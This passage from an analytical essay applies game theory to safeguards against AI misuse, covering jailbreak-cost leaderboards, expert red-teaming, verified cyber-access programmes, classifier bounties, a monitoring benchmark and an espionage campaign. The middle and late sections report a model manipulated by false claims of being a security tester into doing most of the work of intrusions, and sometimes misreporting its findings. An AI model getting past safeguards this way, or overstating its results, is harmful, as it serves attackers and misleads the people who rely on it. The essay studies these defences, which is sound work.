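The theorem also compares only flaws that somebody finds. If 60 per cent of hackers were malicious and the entry cost were 3, malicious hackers would find the closed system's flaw first 36 per cent of the time and the open system's 48 per cent of the time. The closed system would be safer overall because hackers would often leave it unexamined. When there are many hackers, somebody finds the flaw in nearly every system. Park and Park prove that closed systems are then more likely to be exploited overall, provided that malicious hackers are clearly overrepresented among those with the most to gain.

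These assumptions fit a safety filter only in part. The model gives every hacker the same entry cost, but a ban for testing a filter hurts a researcher who relies on her account more than a malicious hacker who can open another. That difference would leave an even larger share of malicious hackers among those who test the filter. The result also requires at least a few honest hackers who can examine an open system at no cost. An ordinary user who comes across a failure and reports it would meet this requirement.

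The assumption that an honest finder's report leads to a repair is more doubtful. A software patch can remove a flaw, but a change to a filter may stop only one version of an attack or make the filter refuse more testers. Publishing the filter would also let misusers attack a private copy, where the provider could not learn from their failed attempts.

However, openness in Park and Park's sense includes publishing how a system works, promising not to sue researchers, and paying them for reports. A provider can do the last two without releasing its filter. In the first example, if payments made a flaw worth 12 to honest hackers, only they would examine the closed system.

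### What a search costs

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on at least 75 per cent of harmful requests in a subject (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The table gives the estimated cost in dollars of finding one.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
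|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 102 | >14,200 | 136 | 164 | 206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 307 | >14,200 | 393 | 316 | 581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 | >14,200 |

The better-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are simpler averages of the money spent per method found.

A figure of ">14,200" means that the random search behind these estimates found nothing. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work, which puts a lower bound on the cost of the same kind of search. The bound doesn't show that a working method exists, or that a different kind of search would cost as much.

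The estimates include the fees for sending queries to the model, but not the attacker's working time or the risk of losing his account. They apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and tests candidates efficiently. For an attacker who tests them inefficiently, the costs for Grok and Gemini were about 5 to 11 times as high.

Skill can greatly reduce the number of candidates an attacker has to test. Among 1,000 random candidates, 6.3 per cent were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 1.8 per cent for Gemini. Among 500 candidates chosen by an experienced tester, the figures were 77 and 46 per cent. In the discovery race, that would multiply *r* by about 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. The tests excluded methods that adapt to a model's responses, and such methods may be more effective. But Timm and colleagues checked only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they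 were correct, so some of the methods may be less useful than they appear.

Even the two weaker models resisted the random search in biology. This fits the prediction that providers invest most where they expect the greatest loss, although the same models did badly on chemical and nuclear weapons, which could also kill many people. Grok's progress in biology didn't carry over to other subjects. The experienced tester found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in every other subject.

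### What experts can do in a few hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, measures how long its experts take to defeat a model's safeguards. It found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the institute's testing team, gives a range of about 30 minutes to five hours across different providers' latest models.

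More recent figures are also in hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in spring 2026. The security company Penligent, summarising OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6, writes that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to find, though the testers had much more access than an ordinary user.

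These findings show that failing to find a jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the institute's experts did. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that theirs worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The two groups used different methods, and OpenAI may have repaired the weakness between the tests. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $1,200, far below FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for the strongest models.

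Finding a jailbreak doesn't always require hours of expert work either, because the AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Providers can automate their own searches too. OpenAI says it used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that is over $700,000, many times what these attackers spent. But the provider has to find as many weaknesses as it can, because a misuser needs only one.

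The cost of finding a weakness must also rise with the misuser's gain. In the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers switched off the models' cyber safeguards and gave them a simulated company network to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A method for getting past Astra's filter could therefore be worth much more to a misuser than one for Sol's. If it made *v* ten times as large, the provider would need to make *mμ* ten times as large to deter the misuser, even if Astra's filter were as hard to defeat as Sol's.

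### When one person searches for everyone

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) calls a universal jailbreak "a reusable key". The deterrence condition applies to the person who finds the key, but someone who gets a copy doesn't have to search. Suppose a method costs $14,200 to find and is worth $500 to each burglar. No burglar would search for it just for his own use, but a finder who could sell it to 29 of them for $500 each would cover his costs. If he published it to impress other people, the burglars would pay nothing.

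In the discovery race, sharing raises *v*. If 100 burglars each pay the finder the full value of the method, *v* rises from 4 to 400, and the provider has to raise both *m* and *μ* to 20 rather than 2 to deter the finder.

But a method that many people use is also easier for the provider to notice. If that made repair 100 times as fast, it would cancel the extra value. If it made repair only ten times as fast, the provider would still need to find weaknesses ten times as quickly. FAR.AI's researchers expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because providers patch them, so they adapted the underlying ideas instead. A finder can do the same, so repairing the published version may not make the method worthless.

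Sharing is hardest to counter when the weakness is in an open-weight model. Research by the London-based group Tech Against Terrorism, reported in The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026), found that people could strip the safeguards from leading models within three days. All 13 stripped copies it tested failed. The group calls this "a proliferation problem". The developer can't repair a copy it doesn't control, so *μ* is zero and no amount of testing after release can satisfy the deterrence condition. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test how hard a model's safeguards are to strip before they release it. If stripping took three months instead of three days, the first stripped copy would appear later, but everyone after that could download it just as easily.

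## Verified access for sensitive uses

Besides judging users by what they type and how they behave, a provider can reserve its most sensitive help for people who prove who they are and what work they do. This keeps misusers out if faking an identity takes more money or effort than the access is worth to them, provided that legitimate users can still manage to prove a true one. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for computer security, and approved users can get far more help than ordinary ones. The programmes are weakest against misusers who need to fake little, such as a security tester's dishonest colleague, and their requirements are hardest for people who work alone to meet.

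### When proof separates the types

A provider learns little from a user's claim of good purpose, because a misuser can make the same claim just as easily. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how an action that takes effort can be more informative. In his model, some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education takes the productive workers half as much effort. Suppose the effort of taking a course is equivalent to losing 0.75 in wages for them and 1.5 for the others, and employers pay 2 to people who have taken it and 1 to everyone else. Only the productive workers gain by taking the course, so employers can identify them even if it teaches nothing useful.

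Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described the reverse arrangement in 1976, in which the uninformed side moves first. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from risky ones offers full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. Risky customers choose full cover, and careful ones accept partial cover. Economists call this screening and Spence's version signalling. A provider that publishes several levels of access, each with its own requirements, is screening its users.

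Both kinds of worker in Spence's model gain the same amount from the course, but a misuser may gain much more from a language model than a legitimate user does. The burden of proving legitimate use must therefore be greater than the gain for a misuser and smaller than the gain for a legitimate user. A heavier burden on the misuser is not enough by itself.

Suppose full access is worth 20 to the security tester and 50 to the burglar. Verifying reduces her payoff by 2 in time and paperwork, while obtaining a false identity reduces his by 30.

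| | Tester | Burglar | Burglar who may be traced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Value of access | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of proof | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| Expected loss from tracing | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Net gain | 18 | 20 | −10 |

The burglar's expected cost is 15 times the tester's, but he still applies. The last column adds a 60 per cent chance that someone traces the misuse to him, in which case he loses 50. This raises his expected cost to 60, so he does not apply. Any chance of tracing above 40 per cent would deter him.

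More paperwork for every applicant wouldn't have worked, because an extra burden of 19 would drive the tester away and still leave the burglar with a gain of 1. The provider needs requirements that testers can meet much more easily than burglars can, such as a professional certificate that the tester already holds.

The provider can also offer less access. If limited access were worth 16 to the tester and 25 to the burglar, the burglar wouldn't pay 30 for a false identity to get it, even with no chance of being traced. The tester would lose 4 compared with full access, much as the careful customer gives up some insurance.

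Competition can undo this separation. Rothschild and Stiglitz found that when risky customers are rare, a rival insurer can attract everyone with a single contract, and the separate contracts for risky and safe customers then fail. Similarly, a rival AI company that gave full access without checks would attract testers who disliked the paperwork, and burglars would follow them.

### Misusers who get round the check

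A burglar who steals a tester's account doesn't need a false identity, and an investigation will lead to the tester first. If the theft costs him 5 and nobody traces it to him, he gains 45.

An insider has already passed the check under his own name. He faces the same 60 per cent chance of losing 50, so his expected loss is 30 and his net gain is 20. The provider could deter him by ensuring that he loses more than about 83 if traced, which might be realistic for someone with a career to protect.

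A company set up by a foreign intelligence service is harder to deter. It can have a genuine registration, real employees and some honest clients. If access is worth 500 to the service and the company costs 100 to run, a 60 per cent chance of losing 50 hardly matters. The service may also protect its staff from prosecution, which makes even that loss unlikely.

Anthropic's criteria for refusing an organisation in its *Cyber Verification Program* include the risk that the organisation could divert the capabilities or be forced to share access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Spence distinguished signals, which people can choose to acquire, from indices, which they can't change. An organisation's legal environment is close to an index. It may help to identify front companies, but it counts against honest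 firms in the same country.

Imperfect proof can still be useful. In the earlier example about pathogens, the provider refused everyone because the harm from serving a misuser was a million times the benefit of serving a legitimate user, far above the limit of about 99,000. Suppose a check admits 90 per cent of legitimate researchers and 5 per cent of misusers. The ratio of legitimate users to misusers is then 18 times higher among those admitted, which raises the limit to about 1.8 million. The provider can now answer unflagged requests from verified researchers. But if the misusers who passed were twice as dangerous as the average misuser, the harm would be two million times the benefit, and the provider should go back to refusing everyone.

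### What OpenAI checks and unlocks

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more levels, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak.

Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key for their account. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and doesn't offer access in every region. The identity check includes a government document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Organisations describe their security work, undergo a check of basic company information and accept extra legal terms.

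The first level, Daybreak Blue, is for most defenders. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Blue removes the separate filters around general-purpose models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol but leaves the models' own trained refusals in place. Astra, another general-purpose model, is an exception and keeps its standard safeguards under Blue. Daybreak Red, which needs separate approval, adds models trained for security work that refuse much less often. The strongest of these, GPT‑6 Cyber, needs a further approval.

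Approved users still face some refusals and monitoring. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI checks whether GPT‑6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user has authority to do, and by default accepts API requests only from approved networks. The authority check matters because proof of a tester's identity doesn't show whose system she is attacking.

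The legal terms add to what a misuser can lose. An organisation that gives OpenAI false information breaches its contract. If anyone uses its approved accounts in violation of the terms, the organisation must pay third parties' claims against OpenAI, without the usual limits on its liability. These terms may deter an established security firm, but not a shell company with no assets.

### What Anthropic checks and unlocks

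In October 2026 Anthropic merged two existing arrangements into one programme with three levels. The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who may apply | Work it unlocks | User limit |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | None by default |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, developing exploits | 75 |
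| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 |

All applicants describe their work. Individuals supply a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, and organisations also give their registration details. For Red Team access, Anthropic wants evidence that is easy for a real testing firm to produce and hard for an attacker to fake, such as an accreditation or a credit for a recently discovered flaw. The organisation must also attest that it carries out background checks and controls the devices its staff use. Anthropic reviews applications for the top level together with the US government.

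By default, Anthropic keeps records of how programme members use the models, and people review the requests that its automated systems flag. Extortion, the mass destruction of data, and any request with a stated malicious purpose remain forbidden at every level. The usual biology safeguards still apply to verified security testers.

The burglar may not need verified access for the request in the running example. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its ordinary models can still look for flaws in source code that the user owns. The burglar can claim that the code is his, as before. He would need verified access to confirm that the flaws can be exploited or to have the model carry out a break-in.

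### How much the levels differ

Both companies have tested how much attack work a model completes at different levels. The figures are percentages.

| Test | No verified access | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, advanced security requests | 1.5 | 2.0 | 95.0 |
| Anthropic, multistage operations | 0 | 8 | 68 |

The lower level is Blue or Defense, and the higher one is Red or Red Team. The two companies' results aren't comparable, because OpenAI counted requests that the model completed, while Anthropic counted whole operations that succeeded in 50 trials. OpenAI also used a specially trained model for its higher level. In Anthropic's test, the safeguards never intervened at the higher level, so the 32 per cent that failed did so for other reasons.

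These results fit the screening model. Someone who uses false papers to get the lower level of access gets little help with the most dangerous work, so he has less reason to buy them. The lower level is still worth something to him because confirming which flaws are real helps attackers as well as defenders.

The higher levels look more like an all-or-nothing decision. Once a misuser has Red Team access, Anthropic depends mainly on monitoring and on blocks for extreme actions, such as deploying ransomware. Separation at this level therefore requires a high chance of tracing misuse, because the gain from a successful fraud is large.

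### What the results show about approval and error

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for critical software, grew from about 50 partner organisations to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*). Calculating an approval rate for either programme would also require the number of applicants.

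The evidence on benefits is stronger. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because the data come from a survey of a limited number of partners. But partners might have found some of these flaws with other tools, and finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody repairs it.

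Some legitimate users have probably been excluded by mistake. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still not getting access, although Anthropic had verified them immediately. This is one unconfirmed account, and the two companies may have different criteria. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical fault in its verification process, after which it removed some individuals' Blue access and asked them to reapply. In its notice, OpenAI doesn't say how many people were affected or whether the fault had let in unqualified applicants.

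OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it. That makes it harder for a misuser to learn which part of a false application failed, but it also makes it harder for a genuine tester to correct a rejected application. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. If each false application had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, a misuser who made ten would have about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one approved. Linking repeated applications to the same person would reduce that chance.

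Participant numbers and counts of flaws can't show how often verified users abuse their access. OpenAI says it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. A useful safety report would give the number of verified accounts the company investigated, the number that had been misused, and whether each misused account was genuine, stolen or verified with a false identity. Those cases need different remedies, and a single total wouldn't show which requirement had failed.

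### The case for verification and the privacy objection

Verified access lets the provider treat the tester and the burglar differently. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer has safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally. Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders face high refusal rates across the leading models. If the provider can't make its filter precise enough, knowing more about the user lets it help some of these defenders without loosening the filter for everyone.

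Verified access reduces a tester's privacy. To get full access, she has to give the provider identity documents and let it keep a record of her work. That record may describe unrepaired flaws in a client's systems, so a thief who stole it would have a list of targets.

But the provider can't simply delete the records. In the example, the burglar stays away only if the chance of tracing him is above 40 per cent, and without records it might be far lower. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage that they control, and some organisations already have exemptions from retention. This helps large customers most, because an independent researcher probably has less power to negotiate where her data is stored.

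### The burden on small teams

Verification takes less work per person in a large organisation. Suppose an application takes 60 units of work, and access is worth 20 units to each tester. A team of 75 does less than 1 unit of work per person, but a firm of two would have to do 30 per person, so it gives up. A student who would use the model for one project may value access at only 1 unit, and so wouldn't apply even if it took just 2 units of work. The check then excludes people with no harmful intent.

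Some rules exclude small teams no matter how much they would pay. To qualify for Anthropic's Red Team level, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two testers with security certificates, so a consultant who works alone and lacks such proof can't qualify. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that such programmes protect companies that can afford compliance, while the independent maintainers of the open-source software those companies rely on face automated searches for flaws without the same tools.

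This objection is partly out of date for the lower levels, since Anthropic accepts individual maintainers for Defense access. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) also reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for defenders short of resources. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for open-source software. Subsidies matter because the computing is expensive. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, cost $1.2 million.

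Small organisations can also hire someone who has access. In OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), approved security companies use the models on their customers' behalf without passing on access. This lets more organisations benefit while keeping the number of verified users small. But customers have to pay the security company, and consultants who work alone may lose business to the approved firms.

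Another complaint is that verification restrains defenders more than attackers. Some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Suppose such a model gives the burglar 35 of the 50 he would get from full access. A false identity would cost him 30 and gain him only 15 more, so he wouldn't apply. The programme would only divert him to the open-weight model, which might still be a better tool than a tester with limited access has. The argument for loosening a filter as substitutes appear therefore applies to verification too.

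### Companies as gatekeepers

These programmes give private companies a large say in who may do advanced security research. Both OpenAI and Anthropic can withdraw access at their own discretion. They also consider more than an applicant's honesty. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists the ability to strengthen the wider field of security as a factor in its decisions, which could favour well-known firms over unknown researchers. A foreign operator that needs Anthropic's highest level of access also depends on a review involving the US government.

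The companies have reasons for keeping this discretion. With a complete public checklist, a front company would know exactly which documents to prepare, and if removing members were slow, a misuser would keep access while appealing. OpenAI also says that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access to its specialised models. This answers the worry that customers can buy approval, though outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI applies the rule.

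Applicants should be able to appeal to an independent reviewer even if the provider keeps its checks secret. The reviewer could see the confidential evidence and overturn mistakes without publishing the checks. If a user appealed against removal, the provider could suspend access until the appeal was decided, so a misuser couldn't keep access by delaying it. An independent appeal would protect a wrongly rejected tester better than reapplying to the same company, especially if the company had misunderstood her work and wasn't just missing a document.

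## Deployed safeguards compared with the predictions

The games predict that misusers will copy any claim of good purpose that takes no effort to make, and that a provider judging requests one at a time will miss harm spread over many. They also predict that stricter filters will make misuse harder before they stop it, that stopping more attacks will burden legitimate users, and that bans will deter misuse only if accounts are hard to replace.

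Two well-documented cases bear on these predictions: a filter that Anthropic has tested and rebuilt several times, and a spying campaign that got past the company's safeguards in 2025. They support the predictions about free claims, single requests and rising costs. They also show that the prediction about legitimate users does not hold as a general rule, but they do not test the one about bans.

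### A filter trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a list of rules, called a constitution. It permits subjects such as the properties of household chemicals and forbids others, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers added translated, reworded and disguised versions. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

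One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the response as the model writes it and stops the response if the score crosses a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to test a prototype filter by looking for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000. After more than an estimated 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. The researchers then built a more practical filter, which cut the success rate of attacks in automated tests from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7 per cent. No single filter in the study achieved both the prototype's result against human testers and the later filter's small increase in refusals.

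In February 2025 Anthropic opened an eight-question test to the public. The Decoder (2025) reports that someone passed all eight levels after about 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours of combined effort. Anthropic has since confirmed that one participant found a universal jailbreak.

The programmer Simon Willison objected to this testing's goal of finding a universal method, because a method that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic chose this goal because a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't check the answers himself. This is a good reason for weapons, but a burglar who wants one list of flaws doesn't need a universal method.

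### What the newer versions improved

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successors. The first checks each answer together with its question, as described earlier. The second adds a less compute-intensive classifier in front, so that the more intensive one checks only about a tenth of the traffic. The third uses a probe on the model's internal activations to check every exchange first. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system refuses if a weighted average of the two scores is too high.

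This changes the threshold game, in which every flagged request led to a refusal. A flag from the probe only leads to a second check, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low without refusing many legitimate users. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 get a second check and 500 end in a refusal. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so a disguise that gets past one may still be caught by the other.

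The table compares the versions. "Serious weakness" means a method that got the guarded model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Test queries per serious weakness | Live traffic refused | Computing cost, old system = 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 53,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer together | 113,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
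| Cheap classifier first | 114,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic reports an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper to a final 0.05 per cent. But the old system in this table refused only 0.073 per cent of live traffic, and the fall from that rate is about a third.

The improvement in security is also less certain than the table suggests. Testers found one serious weakness in the final version in about 198,000 queries. If that version were no better than the one before it, and each query had the same independent chance of success, the testers would have had a 48 per cent chance of finding at most one. Even for a filter as weak as the oldest in the table, the chance would have been 12 per cent. The reduction in the amount of computing needed is much more certain, because it doesn't depend on how many weaknesses testers happened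 to find.

Besides the classifiers, a risk report by Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bounty programme, threat intelligence and rapid response to new attacks.

### A spying campaign that passed as security testing

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences, and gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation.

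Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the attack had gone on for so long. Over the next ten days it traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for computer security and began work on detecting such attacks earlier. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the delay before detection is unknown, but the group had time to break into networks and steal data.

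Outsiders have good reason to question parts of this account. Anthropic names no victims and publishes no network addresses or malicious files that other companies could look for in their own records. It also gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state and doesn't show how it calculated the 80 to 90 per cent. Anthropic sells AI models, so it may benefit from a story about how capable they are, and it uses this one to argue that defenders need them too. However, the details that matter most for the games are more believable, because admitting that a false claim fooled its model doesn't flatter Anthropic.

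### Free claims of good purpose

The campaign supports the prediction that misusers will imitate such claims. The operators said what a real tester would say, with almost no effort.

The claim also worked, so Claude was still giving it some weight, as can happen before a cheap-talk game reaches equilibrium. Anthropic later required testers to prove who they are before getting help with the riskiest work, which is the response that follows from the game.

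One campaign isn't enough to measure how little information a user's claim to be a tester now carries. That would require knowing how often real testers and misusers each make the claim, and Anthropic can count only the misusers it catches.

### Harm spread over many requests

The GTG-1002 case also supports this prediction, since the group's individual tasks got past the safeguards and it was detected through its pattern of activity over time. The misuse-monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues provides a more controlled test. It contains about 6,200 records of work by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In 582 of the records, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests.

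The researchers compared monitors that were allowed to flag at most 10 per cent of harmless records. A monitor that received only the agent's latest message caught 78 per cent of the harmful records, while the same model caught 96 per cent when it received the whole history.

Seeing earlier requests clearly helps a monitor, but the monitor without them did much better than the theory of mosaics predicts. In a true mosaic every step looks harmless, so a monitor that sees one step at a time would do no better than chance, catching about 10 per cent. In many of these records, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end. If real misusers are equally careless, a monitor that judges single messages will catch many of them.

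Using the full history also does little for legitimate users. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones, it raises about 127 false alarms for each misuser it catches when it uses single messages, and about 104 when it uses the full history.

Catching misuse at the right moment is harder. Pramod and colleagues counted a flag as timely if it came after the agent first committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the goal. The best monitor flagged only half of the harmful records in time, and the monitor with the 96 per cent detection rate flagged 17 per cent in time. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same records they used to score the monitors.

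Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. A provider that cared only about preventing harm wouldn't mind, but many early flags were for preparatory steps that did no direct harm. A security tester might take the same steps and be flagged by mistake. In the GTG-1002 case, by contrast, detection came too late for some victims.

Many monitors also flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the records in which the agent refused as soon as the harm appeared. The benchmark counts these flags as mistakes because the agent did nothing harmful. But they could help a provider decide whether to review an account, since the user did make a harmful request.

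### The misuser's rising costs

The tests of Anthropic's filter support the prediction that stricter filters make misuse harder before they stop it. Testers of the oldest version in the table found four methods that worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. When the classifier checked questions and answers together, they found one, which took 100 hours. They found none for the version that runs a low-compute classifier first, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. Providers vary similarly on the FAR.AI leaderboard, where getting past the safeguards costs from about a hundred dollars to more than the testers spent.

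One tester took 30 hours to find the one serious weakness in the final version, but all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. A misuser who doesn't know whether he will be as lucky should expect to spend closer to the total, unless he is unusually skilled or can buy the method from whoever found it.

Disguise also made the answers worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74 per cent of a set of difficult science questions when they were not disguised. Two methods of disguise that had worked against the older classifiers reduced this to 49 and 32 per cent. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* warns that attackers could probably find methods that do less damage, and the study of 28 jailbreaks described earlier supports this.

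None of this shows when real misusers give up. Paid testers keep going for the prize, and they don't risk prison.

### The burden on legitimate users

The prediction holds when the provider lowers the threshold on the same filter, but it fails when the provider can replace the filter with a better one. Compared with the oldest version in the table, Anthropic's final version had fewer known weaknesses per query, refused less traffic and cost far less to run.

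The same thing seems to have happened in computer security. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the rate at which Anthropic's safety classifiers intervened on one benchmark fell from 42 to 5 per cent, with little change in how well the safeguards resisted attacks. Part of this fall probably reflects a decision to allow more. The security company NeuralTrust notes that Opus 5 is allowed to look for flaws in source code for any user, but its safeguards still block the same search in compiled programs, which is more useful to attackers. A provider can therefore interfere less with legitimate users either by recognising misuse more accurately or by narrowing what it counts as misuse.

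The final filter refuses slightly more traffic than the version before it, 0.050 per cent instead of 0.036. Biologists and chemists may face many more refusals than the average user, because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. The self-play experiments described earlier also show that training a model to resist attacks can make it refuse more harmless requests.

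### Bans and replacement accounts

The prediction about bans is untested. Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts over ten days, but doesn't say whether the group tried to replace them or how quickly it could have done so. There is evidence that the group had already passed its access to victims' networks to other teams, so it would have kept much of what it had gained even if it never used Claude again.

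Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, links Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse to 37 other labels like GTG-1002. Bans have evidently not ended organised misuse, but the longer list could also mean that Anthropic has become better at finding it.

A provider could test the prediction by making accounts harder to replace in some countries before others, then comparing the rates of misuse. However, the observed rates could also fall because misusers moved elsewhere or disguised their misuse better.

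### Limiting the answer instead of guessing the purpose

Each of these safeguards leads to a decision to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used to train GPT-5. The model learns to judge whether its answer would be dangerous, rather than whether the user seems malicious. It can answer fully, give only general information, or refuse and suggest a safer alternative.

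Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks at a distance. OpenAI's older o3 model answered one fully and refused the other because its wording sounded more suspicious, so a misuser could get the details by making the request sound innocent. GPT-5 withheld the details even when the request sounded innocent, and offered general safety advice instead.

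During training, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get 0.1 and a safe general answer 0.6, so the model learns to give the most helpful answer that is still safe.

This changes the provider's best choice in the game. In the opening example, with ten burglars among 1,000 senders and a loss of 200 for each burglar served, a full answer yielded −1,010, so the provider did best to refuse. Suppose the provider can also give a general answer, which is worth 0.4 to each legitimate user and causes a loss of 5 for each burglar. That yields 396 − 50 = 346, which is better than refusing.

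The general answer also makes it pointless to hide a harmful purpose in the prompt, because both types of user get the same reply. A misuser could still try to disguise the dangerous content of the answer, or collect several safe answers and combine them.

The provider gains from a partial answer only when it helps legitimate users much more than misusers. General advice about secure programming won't replace the list of flaws that a tester needs. The provider's belief about the user therefore still matters. If only one user in 10,000 were a burglar, as might be true after an identity check, a full answer would yield about 980 per 1,000 users and the general one about 400. OpenAI also still judges purpose, refusing users who state a clear intention to do harm even if it would otherwise allow the information.

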